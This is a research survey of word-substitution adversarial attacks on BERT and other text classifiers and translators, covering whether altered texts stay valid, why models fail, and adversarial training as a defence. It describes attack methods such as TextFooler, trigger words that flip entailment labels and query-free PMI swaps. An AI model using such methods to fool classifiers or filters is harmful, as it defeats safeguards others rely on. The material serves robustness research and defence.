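*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that an attack on a sentiment classifier must not change the text's correct label. If it does, the model's new label may be right. One review praises a film-maker for finding "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". TextFooler changed "powerful" to "pompous" and "intrigue" to "plots", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. This counted as a successful attack, but many readers would also label the altered review negative.

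Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They name four kinds of constraint that an altered text may have to meet, and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- Semantics: the text keeps its meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- Grammaticality: the attack adds no errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
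- Overlap: most of the characters stay the same, which rules out "conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day".
- Non-suspicion: the text doesn't look altered. "Am I gonna compare thee" means the same as the original, but nobody would take it for Shakespeare.

A substitution that keeps a text's meaning usually keeps its correct label, but not always. If the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In sentiment analysis, it is more common that the meaning changes but the label doesn't, since a review can be altered to mean something different and still be just as hostile. It therefore matters whether a study requires that people would still give the text the same label, that the text still means the same thing, or that the change goes unnoticed.

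### Asking people about meaning

According to Jin and colleagues, TextFooler preserves meaning and grammar, and their own judges rated most of its sentences as similar to the originals. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* makes a similar claim for the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues thought the wording of such surveys inflated the attacks' scores, because people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words.

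Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers the original and altered texts with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each pair, and each combination of attack and dataset had 100 successful attacks. The researchers wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's.

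Next, they asked people about word pairs and texts at various similarity scores to find the scores at which people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. This gave a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 for words, where TextFooler had used 0.5, and 0.98 for sentences, measured with a version of BERT trained to compare sentences. They built both thresholds into TextFooler, along with the grammar checker, and attacked BERT again:

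| Dataset | Meaning kept (1–5), original TextFooler | Meaning kept, strict version | Success rate, original TextFooler | Success rate, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in the success rate. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two checks, the success rate on IMDB went back up to 87.1%. Removing only the sentence threshold brought it to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar checker to 15.0%.

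Berger and colleagues found that at a word similarity of 0.9, the average word has fewer than one neighbour in the embedding space. The strict attack therefore often had no substitute to try. A threshold set by average opinion also excludes good swaps that score below it. For both reasons, the results don't show that BERT withstands about 90% of all good synonym swaps.

### Judging one swap at a time

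Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a harsher conclusion in *BERT is Robust!*. They ran four attacks on BERT classifiers for Yelp reviews and AG News topics, then showed crowd workers 100 individual word swaps from each attack, with a few surrounding words for context. Five workers rated each swap from 1 to 7 on whether it preserved the meaning, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average rating (1–7) | Swaps rated above 5 |
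|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

Workers rated PWWS almost as high as TextFooler when they saw the word pairs alone (3.83 against 3.88). Once they saw the context, PWWS's rating fell much further than TextFooler's, as one would expect when a thesaurus offers synonyms for the wrong sense of a word.

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an altered text as valid only if every swap in it is acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words, the share of valid attacks is about

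Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

With q at 0.24, a text's chance of being valid falls from 24% with one swap to 1.4% with three. Summing over all the texts gave a valid share of about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. These figures are the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

The claim is an estimate, since nobody rated the whole texts. The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this overestimates how many texts pass, because several changes together look worse than each one alone. But good swaps may cluster in the same texts, in which case more texts would pass than the formula predicts. One poor swap in a long review also needn't change its overall meaning much, let alone its sentiment.

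Much of TextFooler's success depended on a loose check of sentence similarity. In the version that Hauser and colleagues ran, the check compared each new text with the text as altered so far, as in TextFooler's published pseudocode. When they made it compare each text with the original, at the same threshold, the success rate fell from 90% to 49% on Yelp and from 85% to 25% on AG News. Raising the word-similarity threshold to 0.8 and the sentence-similarity threshold to 0.9 lowered the rates further, to 11% and 8%.

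### How many of the swaps are synonyms

People have to judge whether a swap is acceptable, but a dictionary can show whether the new word is a synonym. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in 4,140 news items to fool BERT. A program worked out the sense of each original word, then looked up the replacement in WordNet. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense. (A breakdown in the appendix puts the figures at 16.2% and 73.2%.)

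Replacing a word with a WordNet synonym can change a sentence's meaning. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" in the sense of praising something, and "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. PWWS treats all three as equally good substitutes, though "I highly urge it" makes little sense.

Attacks that take candidates from embeddings or language models use even fewer synonyms. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense. Another 1.55 were different forms of the same word, and the remaining 27 or so had none of these relations to it. BERT with the word hidden did worse, averaging 0.08 right-sense synonyms in its top 30 proposals. In the IMDB reviews that TextFooler altered to fool BERT, 1.4% of the swaps were right-sense synonyms,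 3.7% were wrong-sense synonyms and 88.3% were unrelated according to WordNet.

This test is too strict to measure validity by itself. WordNet's synonym sets are small, and a word outside them may still preserve the meaning. Chiang and Lee found that under 1% of TextFooler's swaps against BERT on AG News were synonyms for the right sense of the original word, whereas Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted 24% of its swaps in context. The program that picks word senses also makes mistakes. Even so, "synonym substitution" describes these attacks poorly.

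### Why sentence encoders let bad swaps through

The sentence encoder is supposed to catch such errors, but two texts that share nearly all their words usually get nearly the same vector. Suppose a very simple encoder averages the word vectors of "This film has good acting and a very clever plot". Suppose also that the ten vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another. If one word is replaced and the cosine similarity between the old word and the new one is c, the similarity between the two sentences is

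(9 + c) / 10

provided that the new word is unrelated to the other nine. With invented but plausible values of c, replacing "good" gives:

| Replacement for "good" | Word similarity c | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| bad | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| purple | 0.0 | 0.90 |

All three swaps would pass a similarity threshold of 0.85. A threshold of 0.95 would reject "purple" but not "bad", because ordinary embeddings place opposites close together. An average also gives "good" and "has" equal weight, although only "good" carries the opinion. In a 200-word review, even "purple" would leave the similarity at 0.995. Real encoders are more complicated, but *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that length affects them in the same way. Some attacks therefore compare only a window of words around each swap.

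Chiang and Lee tested TextFooler's encoder with a 15-word window. They replaced up to ten of the words TextFooler had altered in news items with words of a single kind, such as right-sense synonyms or antonyms. Right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms got equally high similarity scores, and antonyms scored almost the same. Even random common words kept the similarity at roughly 0.8 or more, while attacks often set their thresholds at about 0.85 or lower. A newer, larger encoder was no better at detecting bad swaps. Two models trained on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms more clearly, but at least one of them still confused the senses. Chiang and Lee attribute this to training, since most encoders never have to distinguish sentences that overlap so heavily.

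Also checking word vectors removes most antonyms if the vectors are counter-fitted. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, these vectors scored 0.98 at distinguishing synonyms that fit the word's sense in the sentence from antonyms. They scored only 0.63 at distinguishing those synonyms from synonyms of the word's other senses, because the distance between two words, such as "recommend" and "urge", is the same in every sentence.

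The grammar checker, LanguageTool, also misses errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per item, and it accepted "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal" as a full sentence. This affects the evaluation of the strict version of TextFooler, whose high word threshold favours other forms of the same word. About 43% of its swaps against BERT on AG News replaced a word with another form of itself, such as "world oil marketed" for "world oil market". LanguageTool found no grammatical errors in the altered texts, but that does not show they had none.

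An attack searches for any text that fools the victim model and passes the checks, so it will also find texts that the checks wrongly accept. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* argues that this can happen whenever a model serves as one of the checks.

### Whether people still give the same label

The altered texts do better if people only have to agree on the label. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a test set called AdvGLUE by attacking five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests that includes SST-2. For most of the attacks, they kept an altered text only if it passed these steps:

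1. It had to fool three victim models (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models), although the attack had targeted only one of them.
2. A word-level attack could change no more than 15% of the words.
3. Five crowd workers labelled the text. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original one.

In Wang and colleagues' study, people rejected a large share of the altered texts they saw, roughly 50% to 70%. Workers disagreed about the label for 30% to 40% of these texts and agreed on a different label for another 20% to 30%. Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of the examples change the meaning or mislead people, but that figure includes the 60% to 80% that automatic steps removed because they didn't fool all three models or changed too many words. For sentiment, the filtering as a whole cut TextFooler's success rate from 95.4% to 9.0% and BERT-Attack's from 39.8%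 to 4.0%.

Attack programs might simply be bad at choosing words. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* by asking 43 crowd workers to attack a RoBERTa classifier with 93.8% accuracy on IMDB. The workers could replace single words in a review and saw the model's confidence after each round of changes, but they had to keep the meaning and grammar intact. Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews.

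| Attacker | Success rate on 170 reviews | Successes that kept the sentiment | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE (replacement only) | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| Particle swarm | 100.0% | 82% | 140,956 |

People used far fewer queries than the programs, though their count excludes the queries needed for the word highlighting that guided them. But they changed the text's sentiment far more often than the programs, despite instructions to preserve it. When they did not have to preserve anything, they fooled the model 86% of the time, so the constraints made the task much harder for them too. Raters found no significant difference in naturalness between the successful human texts and those of any program.

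One of the reviews shows how a text can keep its label but lose its meaning. Its writer wonders how big stars could appear in "one of the dullest movies" they had ever seen. TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", the particle swarm attack with "deepest", and a human worker with "simplest". None of these means "dullest", and "neatest" is closer to praise. The rest of the review was so hostile that raters still judged every version very negative. RoBERTa wrongly classified them as positive, but not because it failed to recognise a synonym.

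Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger survey. They asked 378 people about more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words from IMDB, Yelp and MR, including texts that nine attacks had altered to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. These are the results for seven of the attacks, with all nine in the last row:

| Texts | Correct label | Suspected of being altered | Meaning kept (1–4) |
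|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

People labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. They labelled BAE's and CLARE's texts little better than chance. Both of these attacks take their substitutes from a masked language model, which can produce words with the opposite meaning. Many of the reviews counted as successes for these attacks therefore no longer had a clear sentiment, so the classifier's label could not be called wrong.

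BAE and the particle swarm attack both kept the sentiment in 82% of Mozes and colleagues' IMDB reviews. The length of the reviews is a likely reason, because a long review has plenty of evidence for its sentiment besides the altered words. The volunteers who checked LBA's texts also identified the original label far more often for IMDB reviews than for MR sentences.

### Whether readers notice

People in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey suspected that 60% of the altered texts had been changed, compared with 21% of the originals. They picked out 45% of the changed words in the altered texts they suspected. When they knew how many words to look for, they found 52%. They suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 26% of those they rated "very clear".

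In a smaller test by Morris and colleagues using MR sentences, judges distinguished real sentences from TextFooler's with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to 58.8% on sentences from the strict version, so tighter thresholds also made the changes harder to spot.

These figures probably overstate what an ordinary reader would notice. The participants knew that a program had altered some of the texts, while somebody skimming reviews isn't looking for alterations. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose texts evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words for most attacks, and participants were more suspicious of heavily altered texts. The amount of change had no measurable effect on whether people gave the right label, so this choice of texts doesn't skew the labelling results.

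### Which standard suits which test

Still, some valid examples survive every filter. The strict version of TextFooler fooled BERT on 10.6% of the MR sentences, in one case by changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". With the same constraints, the genetic algorithm, a better search method, reached 12.0% but needed about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27. AdvGLUE's sentiment texts included those that survived its filtering and some that were written by people or made by adding distractions. On these texts, BERT's large version had 33% accuracy and ALBERT, the best model tested, had 67%. Wang and colleagues had selected many of the texts because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa, so the scores are a poor measure of how often such failures occur, but they show that models can fail on texts that people label without difficulty.

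Another reply is that real attackers may not need good English. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who alters an illegal PDF to get it past a filter. The people who download it know it was altered and don't care as long as they can read it. The same is true of spam if the reader can still understand the offer. Dyrmishi and colleagues object that spam, phishing and fake news have to work on people as well as on filters, and that a phishing email in strange English will put its target on guard. Both arguments are right, but they apply to different attackers.

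For a security test, the most useful standard is whether people would still give the altered text the same label. A spam message that passes the filter has to remain spam, but it can describe the pills differently. If the attack depends on deceiving a reader or getting past a moderator, testers should also require that the change go unnoticed. By the label standard, most of TextFooler's successes on sentiment are real classifier errors, but many of BAE's and CLARE's successes on short reviews are not.

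To test language understanding, an altered text must keep the original meaning and be in reasonably normal English. A failure on "neatest movies" is therefore no evidence of whether a model recognises paraphrases. The change can be noticeable to readers, since a model that understands English should cope with a rare but correct synonym. Very few of the published successful attacks meet this standard, and Hauser and colleagues' claim that BERT is robust is fair only if robustness is judged by it.

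Small changes in meaning matter more in translation than in sentiment analysis because a translation should preserve nearly every detail of the source. Michel and colleagues' criterion therefore penalizes an attack for meaning lost from the source.

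## Why small substitutions change the output

Some altered texts get a different label because the substitution changed their meaning. For the rest, researchers have proposed four main explanations. The model may rely on words that happen to accompany a label in its training data, it may not have learned the new word well because the word is rare, it may represent similar texts very differently, or it may split an unfamiliar word into pieces. Much of the evidence is only correlational. In the more informative experiments, researchers change a word or the training data and check whether the errors appear or disappear.

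### Words that go with a label

TextFooler's deletion test finds the words that a prediction depends on, and the attack on BERT did far less damage when Jin and colleagues chose the words to replace at random. This is causal evidence that a few words determine the prediction, but it doesn't show that relying on them is a mistake, since a word like "dull" should matter in a film review.

SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs, provides a clearer example of words that matter for a bad reason. It is used for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *MINIMAL* (2021) cites earlier work in which a classifier reached 67% accuracy from the second sentence alone, even though the label depends on both sentences and guessing would give about 33%. The classifier could do this because the people who wrote the sentences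 tended to use certain words for certain labels.

Wallace and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they were associated with the label "contradiction" in SNLI, then added a top-ranked word to the start of the second sentence in pairs where it followed from the first. One model's accuracy on those pairs fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Adding "no" might change a sentence's meaning, but adding "tv" hardly makes it a contradiction. The researchers found these words using only counts from the training data, without gradients.

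*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) reports that such trigger words affected a model less after extra training on texts where those words appeared equally often under each label. This supports the explanation that the weakness comes from the training data, although the extra training also made the model more familiar with the triggers, which could account for some of the improvement.

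For sentiment, the best evidence comes from Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), who compared 63 classifiers in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. One of their attacks never queries a model. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than chance would predict. With two labels, the score for replacing word w with synonym ŵ is

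[PMI(w, correct) − PMI(ŵ, correct)] + [PMI(ŵ, wrong) − PMI(w, wrong)]

Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" in a positive review lowers the word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "positive" from 6.17 to 0 and raises its PMI with "negative" from 4.11 to 6.48. The swap's score is the sum of the two changes, 6.17 + 2.37 = 8.54. Making the highest-scoring swaps in up to 30% of a text's words fooled the 63 models on an average of 79.0% of MR sentences. The success rate on AG News was 39.6%.

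These swaps did far more damage than random synonyms usually do. In a separate experiment on SST-2, described below, random synonym swaps in up to 20% of the words flipped only about 15% of a convolutional network's correct predictions. The PMI swaps fooled convolutional networks on 84.3% of MR sentences. The swap limits and datasets differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. The PMI swaps fooled BERT and its relatives less often, 45.1% of the time on MR and 19.7% on AG News. So word–label counts explain many of the older networks' errors but a smaller share of BERT's.

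Some of the swaps also change a review's sentiment for human readers. For example, one replacement rule that Yuan and colleagues extracted from their models changes "average" to "mediocre" in positive reviews, which makes them less positive.

### Rare words

"Brainy" probably has such an extreme score because it occurs in very few training reviews. If a word occurs in only three reviews of a balanced training set, the chance that all three have the same label is one in four. It is therefore hard to tell whether a rare word's extreme score comes from its association with a label or from its rarity.

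In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often the replaced words and their substitutes occurred in the training data. The table gives the averages for attacks on RoBERTa, which had 93.4% accuracy on IMDB. The frequencies are natural logarithms, so 6.9 corresponds to about 1,000 occurrences and 4.4 to about 80.

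| Attack | Frequency of replaced words | Frequency of substitutes | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, random synonyms | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% |
| Random words, most damaging synonyms | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5% |
| Genetic attack | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% |

All the attacks replaced common words with rarer ones, a pattern reliable enough for the researchers to build a detector on it. Common words mostly have rarer synonyms, so nearly any swap from a thesaurus will lower word frequency. But rarity alone can't explain RoBERTa's errors, because the random synonyms were the rarest of all and did the least damage. Choosing the most damaging synonym instead of a random one cut accuracy by a further 46 points, although those synonyms were slightly more common.

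Word rarity may matter more for older networks. Against an LSTM on IMDB, the most damaging synonyms were rarer than random ones (2.8 compared with 3.5), though the same comparison on SST-2 showed no clear pattern. One plausible reason for the difference is that RoBERTa was pretrained on a large amount of other text before it was trained on reviews, so a word that is rare in the reviews may still have appeared often in its pretraining data.

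Mozes and colleagues also limited the attacks to substitutes as common as the original words. This made the attacks much weaker, but it also left far fewer candidates to choose from, so the result doesn't show that the rarity of the substitutes caused the errors.

A comparison of four attacks on BERT separates the two explanations better. Hauser and colleagues counted occurrences in the Yelp training data and checked which label each word was most typical of:

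| Attack | Median count, original words | Median count, substitutes | Originals typical of correct label | Substitutes typical of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4,240 | 19 | 73% | 45% |
| PWWS | 5,715 | 13 | 75% | 34% |
| BERT-Attack | 4,521 | 3,398 | 75% | 36% |
| BAE | 4,601 | 44 | 76% | 42% |

BERT-Attack used substitutes that were nearly as common as the original words and still fooled BERT on 93% of the reviews, slightly more than TextFooler. Like the other attacks' substitutes, they were much less typical of the correct label than the words they replaced. Hauser and colleagues suggest that BERT-Attack can use common words because it has the loosest constraints, while attacks limited to closer synonyms depend more on words the model doesn't know. They also remark that nobody would be surprised if replacing words typical of the correct label fooled a model that merely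 counts words. These findings are still correlations, since an attack that looks for damaging words will find words typical of the wrong label whenever the model uses them.

Rare combinations of words may matter more than rare words. *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) analysed six attacks on three models and found that 91% of the altered texts had a lower average word frequency than the originals, while 94% had a lower average frequency of two-word sequences. In one example, the attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning", a more common word in the training data (22 occurrences against 6). But the new sentence, in which children "will be stunning by this tired retread", was ungrammatical. Neither "be stunning" nor "stunning by" occurred in the training data, so low pair frequency is partly a sign of bad English.

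Lu and colleagues then made random swaps in IMDB reviews without trying to fool a model. A convolutional network was about as confident in the correct label as before when the swaps raised the frequency, and less confident when they lowered it. This is better evidence that frequency has an effect than counting words in successful attacks, although rare synonyms are also more likely to have the wrong sense, which could itself lower confidence. Training on swaps chosen to lower the frequency of word pairs protected the models about as well as training on swaps chosen with gradients. Average accuracy on IMDB after attack was 69.3% with the frequency-based training, 68.2% with the gradient-based training and 10.7% with ordinary training.

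### Distances inside the model

BERT's encoder turns a text into a vector, and a small classifier on top reads the label from that vector. If the encoder moves the vector a long way when one word changes, the label can flip even though the texts look alike. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) measured how far the vectors moved:

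| Dataset | Distance from original to altered version | Distance between unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| IMDB | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| AG News | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| DBpedia (14 topics) | 2.8 | 4.8 |

On Yelp, an altered review was almost as far from its original, in vector distance, as from a review of something else. As an explanation for the changed output, this is partly circular. The classifier computes the label from the vector, so a text with a new label must have a vector in a different region. With only two labels, the encoder may also have learned to sort reviews by sentiment and ignore most other differences, which would leave many unrelated reviews close together. If the table included swaps that left the label unchanged, it would show whether successful swaps moved the vector unusually far.

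Meng and colleagues also tried to reduce the distance by training BERT, without labels, to give a text and its altered version similar vectors before training it on labelled reviews. The distance on IMDB fell from 3.0 to 2.3, and TextFooler's success rate fell from 99.0% to 87.8%. The lower success rate suggests that the distance is part of the cause, but the extra training also exposed BERT to many substitutions, and most attacks still succeeded.

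### Words in pieces

Replacing a single word may change several tokens. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "glorious" whole but splits "splendiferous" into "splend", "ifer" and "ous". Replacing the first word with the second makes the input two tokens longer and moves all the later tokens two places. The model also has to infer the new word's meaning from pieces that appeared mostly in other words during training.

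Yuan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the way a classifier splits text into tokens matters. They altered texts to fool one classifier and measured how many also fooled another. Their baseline was two copies of the same classifier trained from different random starting weights. With the PWWS attack, using classifiers that split text differently lowered the share that fooled both by about 29 percentage points. Different architectures lowered it by 15 to 20 points, different word embeddings by 9 to 11, and different numbers of layers by 5 to 7. The order was the same for the genetic attack, but no effect was larger than 5 points.

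These comparisons show that models that read text in different units make different mistakes, but not that splitting a word causes a mistake. Testing that would require substitutes that are equally rare and equally close in meaning but differ in whether the tokenizer splits them. Splitting isn't necessary for an attack to work, since TextFooler fooled the WordCNN and WordLSTM, which read whole words, more often than it fooled BERT.

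### Whether the same text fools another model

If the weakness comes from the training data, a text that fools one model should often fool others trained on the same data. If it comes from one model's vectors or tokens, it should transfer less. Jin and colleagues tested this with TextFooler on IMDB and SNLI, where InferSent and ESIM are older recurrent networks:

| Dataset | Model attacked | Model tested | Normal accuracy | Accuracy on altered texts |
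|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT | WordCNN | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| IMDB | BERT | WordLSTM | 89.8% | 85.1% |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | WordCNN | 89.2% | 74.9% |
| IMDB | WordCNN | BERT | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent | 84.3% | 58.2% |
| SNLI | BERT | ESIM | 86.5% | 54.6% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent | 84.3% | 49.4% |
| SNLI | ESIM | BERT | 89.4% | 59.3% |

Most IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT did not fool the other two networks, whose accuracy on them was about five points below normal. On SNLI, the other two networks' accuracy fell by 26 and 32 points. These comparisons are rough because normal accuracy is measured on all the test texts, not just those the attack altered successfully. On both datasets, texts altered to fool a recurrent network lowered another older network's accuracy more than texts altered to fool BERT did. These results don't support Jin and colleagues' conclusion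 that examples made against the most accurate model, BERT, transfer best.

Reliance on label-correlated words would explain why adversarial texts transfer so well between models on SNLI, where those words are known to reveal the label and every model learned from the same pairs. Rarity could also explain some transfer, since a word that is rare in the training data is rare for every model trained on it. The weak transfer on IMDB fits the explanations based on vectors and tokens better. Even another BERT trained on the same reviews, but with Meng and colleagues' extra training stage, failed on only 22.1% of the TextFooler texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT.

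Text length and changes in the correct label could also explain part of the contrast. The SNLI sentences average eight words, so one swap can change much of the content. Jin and colleagues point out that if "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running", it no longer follows from a sentence about a kid. A model would then be right to change its label, and such examples should "transfer" to every good model. People's labels differed between the original and altered versions of 15% of SNLI pairs, so changes in the correct label probably account for some of the transfer but not all.

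Weak transfer on IMDB also doesn't prove that the models have little in common. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so the model under attack often only barely misclassifies the text. The same text may make a second model less confident without changing its label. Yuan and colleagues found that single examples on AG News fooled another model of the same family only 40% to 45% of the time. But they also used six models together to find swaps that generally lower confidence in the correct label. Those swaps fooled the 63 models on 69.0% of AG News texts and 87.7% of MR sentences, and the attack didn't need to query the target model.

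### When a translator writes what it expects

A translation model can also be misled by the words it has already written. If y_<t stands for those words, x for the source and y_t for the next word, Bayes' rule gives

p(y_t | y_<t, x) ∝ p(y_t | y_<t) · p(x | y_<t, y_t)

The first factor is how likely the word is to follow the translation so far, and the second is how well it accounts for the source text. Neural translators don't compute the two factors separately, but their output still involves a trade-off between them.

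Suppose someone changes "hands" to "hams" in "The surgeon washed her hands before the operation", and the model has so far produced "Die Chirurgin wusch sich vor der Operation die". Suppose also that *Hände* ("hands") is 500 times as likely as *Schinken* ("hams") after those German words, and that "hams" in the source shifts the odds towards *Schinken* by a factor of 50. The odds are still 10 to 1 for *Hände*, so the translation will be fluent but wrong. If the model represents "hams" poorly, the source shifts the odds even less. This would explain why NLLB turned some of ATO's nonsense phrases into sensible ones.

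Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, studied how four translation models, including NLLB and mBART, process an unexpected word internally. They put one wrong article, preposition or noun number into each source sentence. This lowered COMET scores for English-to-Spanish translation by 0.7 to 1.4 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

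They then trained a simple classifier on the vectors from each encoder layer to tell wrong words from correct ones. The classifier generally improved over the first half of the layers, so the encoder was making the error easier to detect. In most cases, the wrong word's vector also moved closer to the vector that the correct word would have had. Issam and colleagues interpret this as detection followed by correction. However, they acknowledge that the vectors might converge simply because the two words have the same neighbours and the encoder mixes in that context.

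Their training experiments are stronger evidence. After NLLB's encoder was trained on sentences with wrong articles, such errors lowered the model's score by only 0.01 COMET points instead of 0.74, and the vectors for the wrong and correct words were nearly identical in the later layers. Training on clean sentences from the same source reduced the drop only to 0.68. Training just the encoder worked about as well as training the whole model, but training just the decoder, which produces the translation, did not. For these errors, at least, much of the problem lies in how the encoder represents the source sentence.

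Pulling an unexpected word towards the one that fits the context corrects a wrong article, but it could also erase a deliberate substitution, such as "hams" for "hands". Issam and colleagues tested only grammatical errors, including some that an attack had chosen to lower BLEU, so the effect on word substitutions is still a guess. Researchers could test it by replacing the encoder's vector for "hams" with its vector for "hands" at different layers and finding the layer at which this stops changing the German translation.

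## Training and filtering as defences

Training NLLB further on sentences with wrong articles removed nearly all the damage such errors did to its translations. Word substitutions are harder to train against, because every text allows an enormous number of them and the most damaging ones change as the model learns. Researchers have found several ways to approximate this training and also tried to undo substitutions before the text reaches the model.

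### Attacking the training texts

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs paired with their correct answers. In its ideal form, it looks for the parameters θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x is a training text with the correct label y, S(x) is the set of x and every text that the allowed substitutions can produce from it, L is the model's loss, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum selects the version of each text on which the current model has the highest loss. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters to minimise the average loss on those versions.

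Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that an IMDB review has an average of 6¹⁰⁸, or about 10⁸⁴, versions when using the genetic attack's candidates. A greedy attack needs only about a thousand queries, but training would require one attack per review, repeated whenever the parameters had changed much.

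The shortcut that takes the least computation is to attack an ordinary model once and add the altered texts to the training data, as Jin and colleagues did with TextFooler. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, used this as a baseline, with PWWS as the attack. Under a new PWWS attack, an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB was 29.3% with the extra training and 26.3% without it, while a WordCNN's fell from 13.5% to 10.5%. The added texts exploit the first model's weaknesses, which differ from those of the retrained model.

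In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) generated new adversarial texts before each pass through the training data. Their attack, A2T, is a faster version of TextFooler. It ranks words by gradient instead of by deleting them one at a time, looks up replacement words in a stored list of neighbours, and checks similarity with a smaller encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. They attacked only 20% of the training texts per pass, and attacking more did not make BERT more robust.

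They then ran new attacks on BERT with and without this training. These are the success rates:

| Attack | IMDB, ordinary BERT | IMDB, trained with A2T | MR, ordinary BERT | MR, trained with A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

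On IMDB, the training helped against every attack, including PWWS and particle swarm, which take their candidate replacement words from other sources. On MR, it helped somewhat against A2T itself and particle swarm, but barely against the other three. Accuracy on unaltered texts rose slightly, from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB and from 85.40% to 85.61% on MR.

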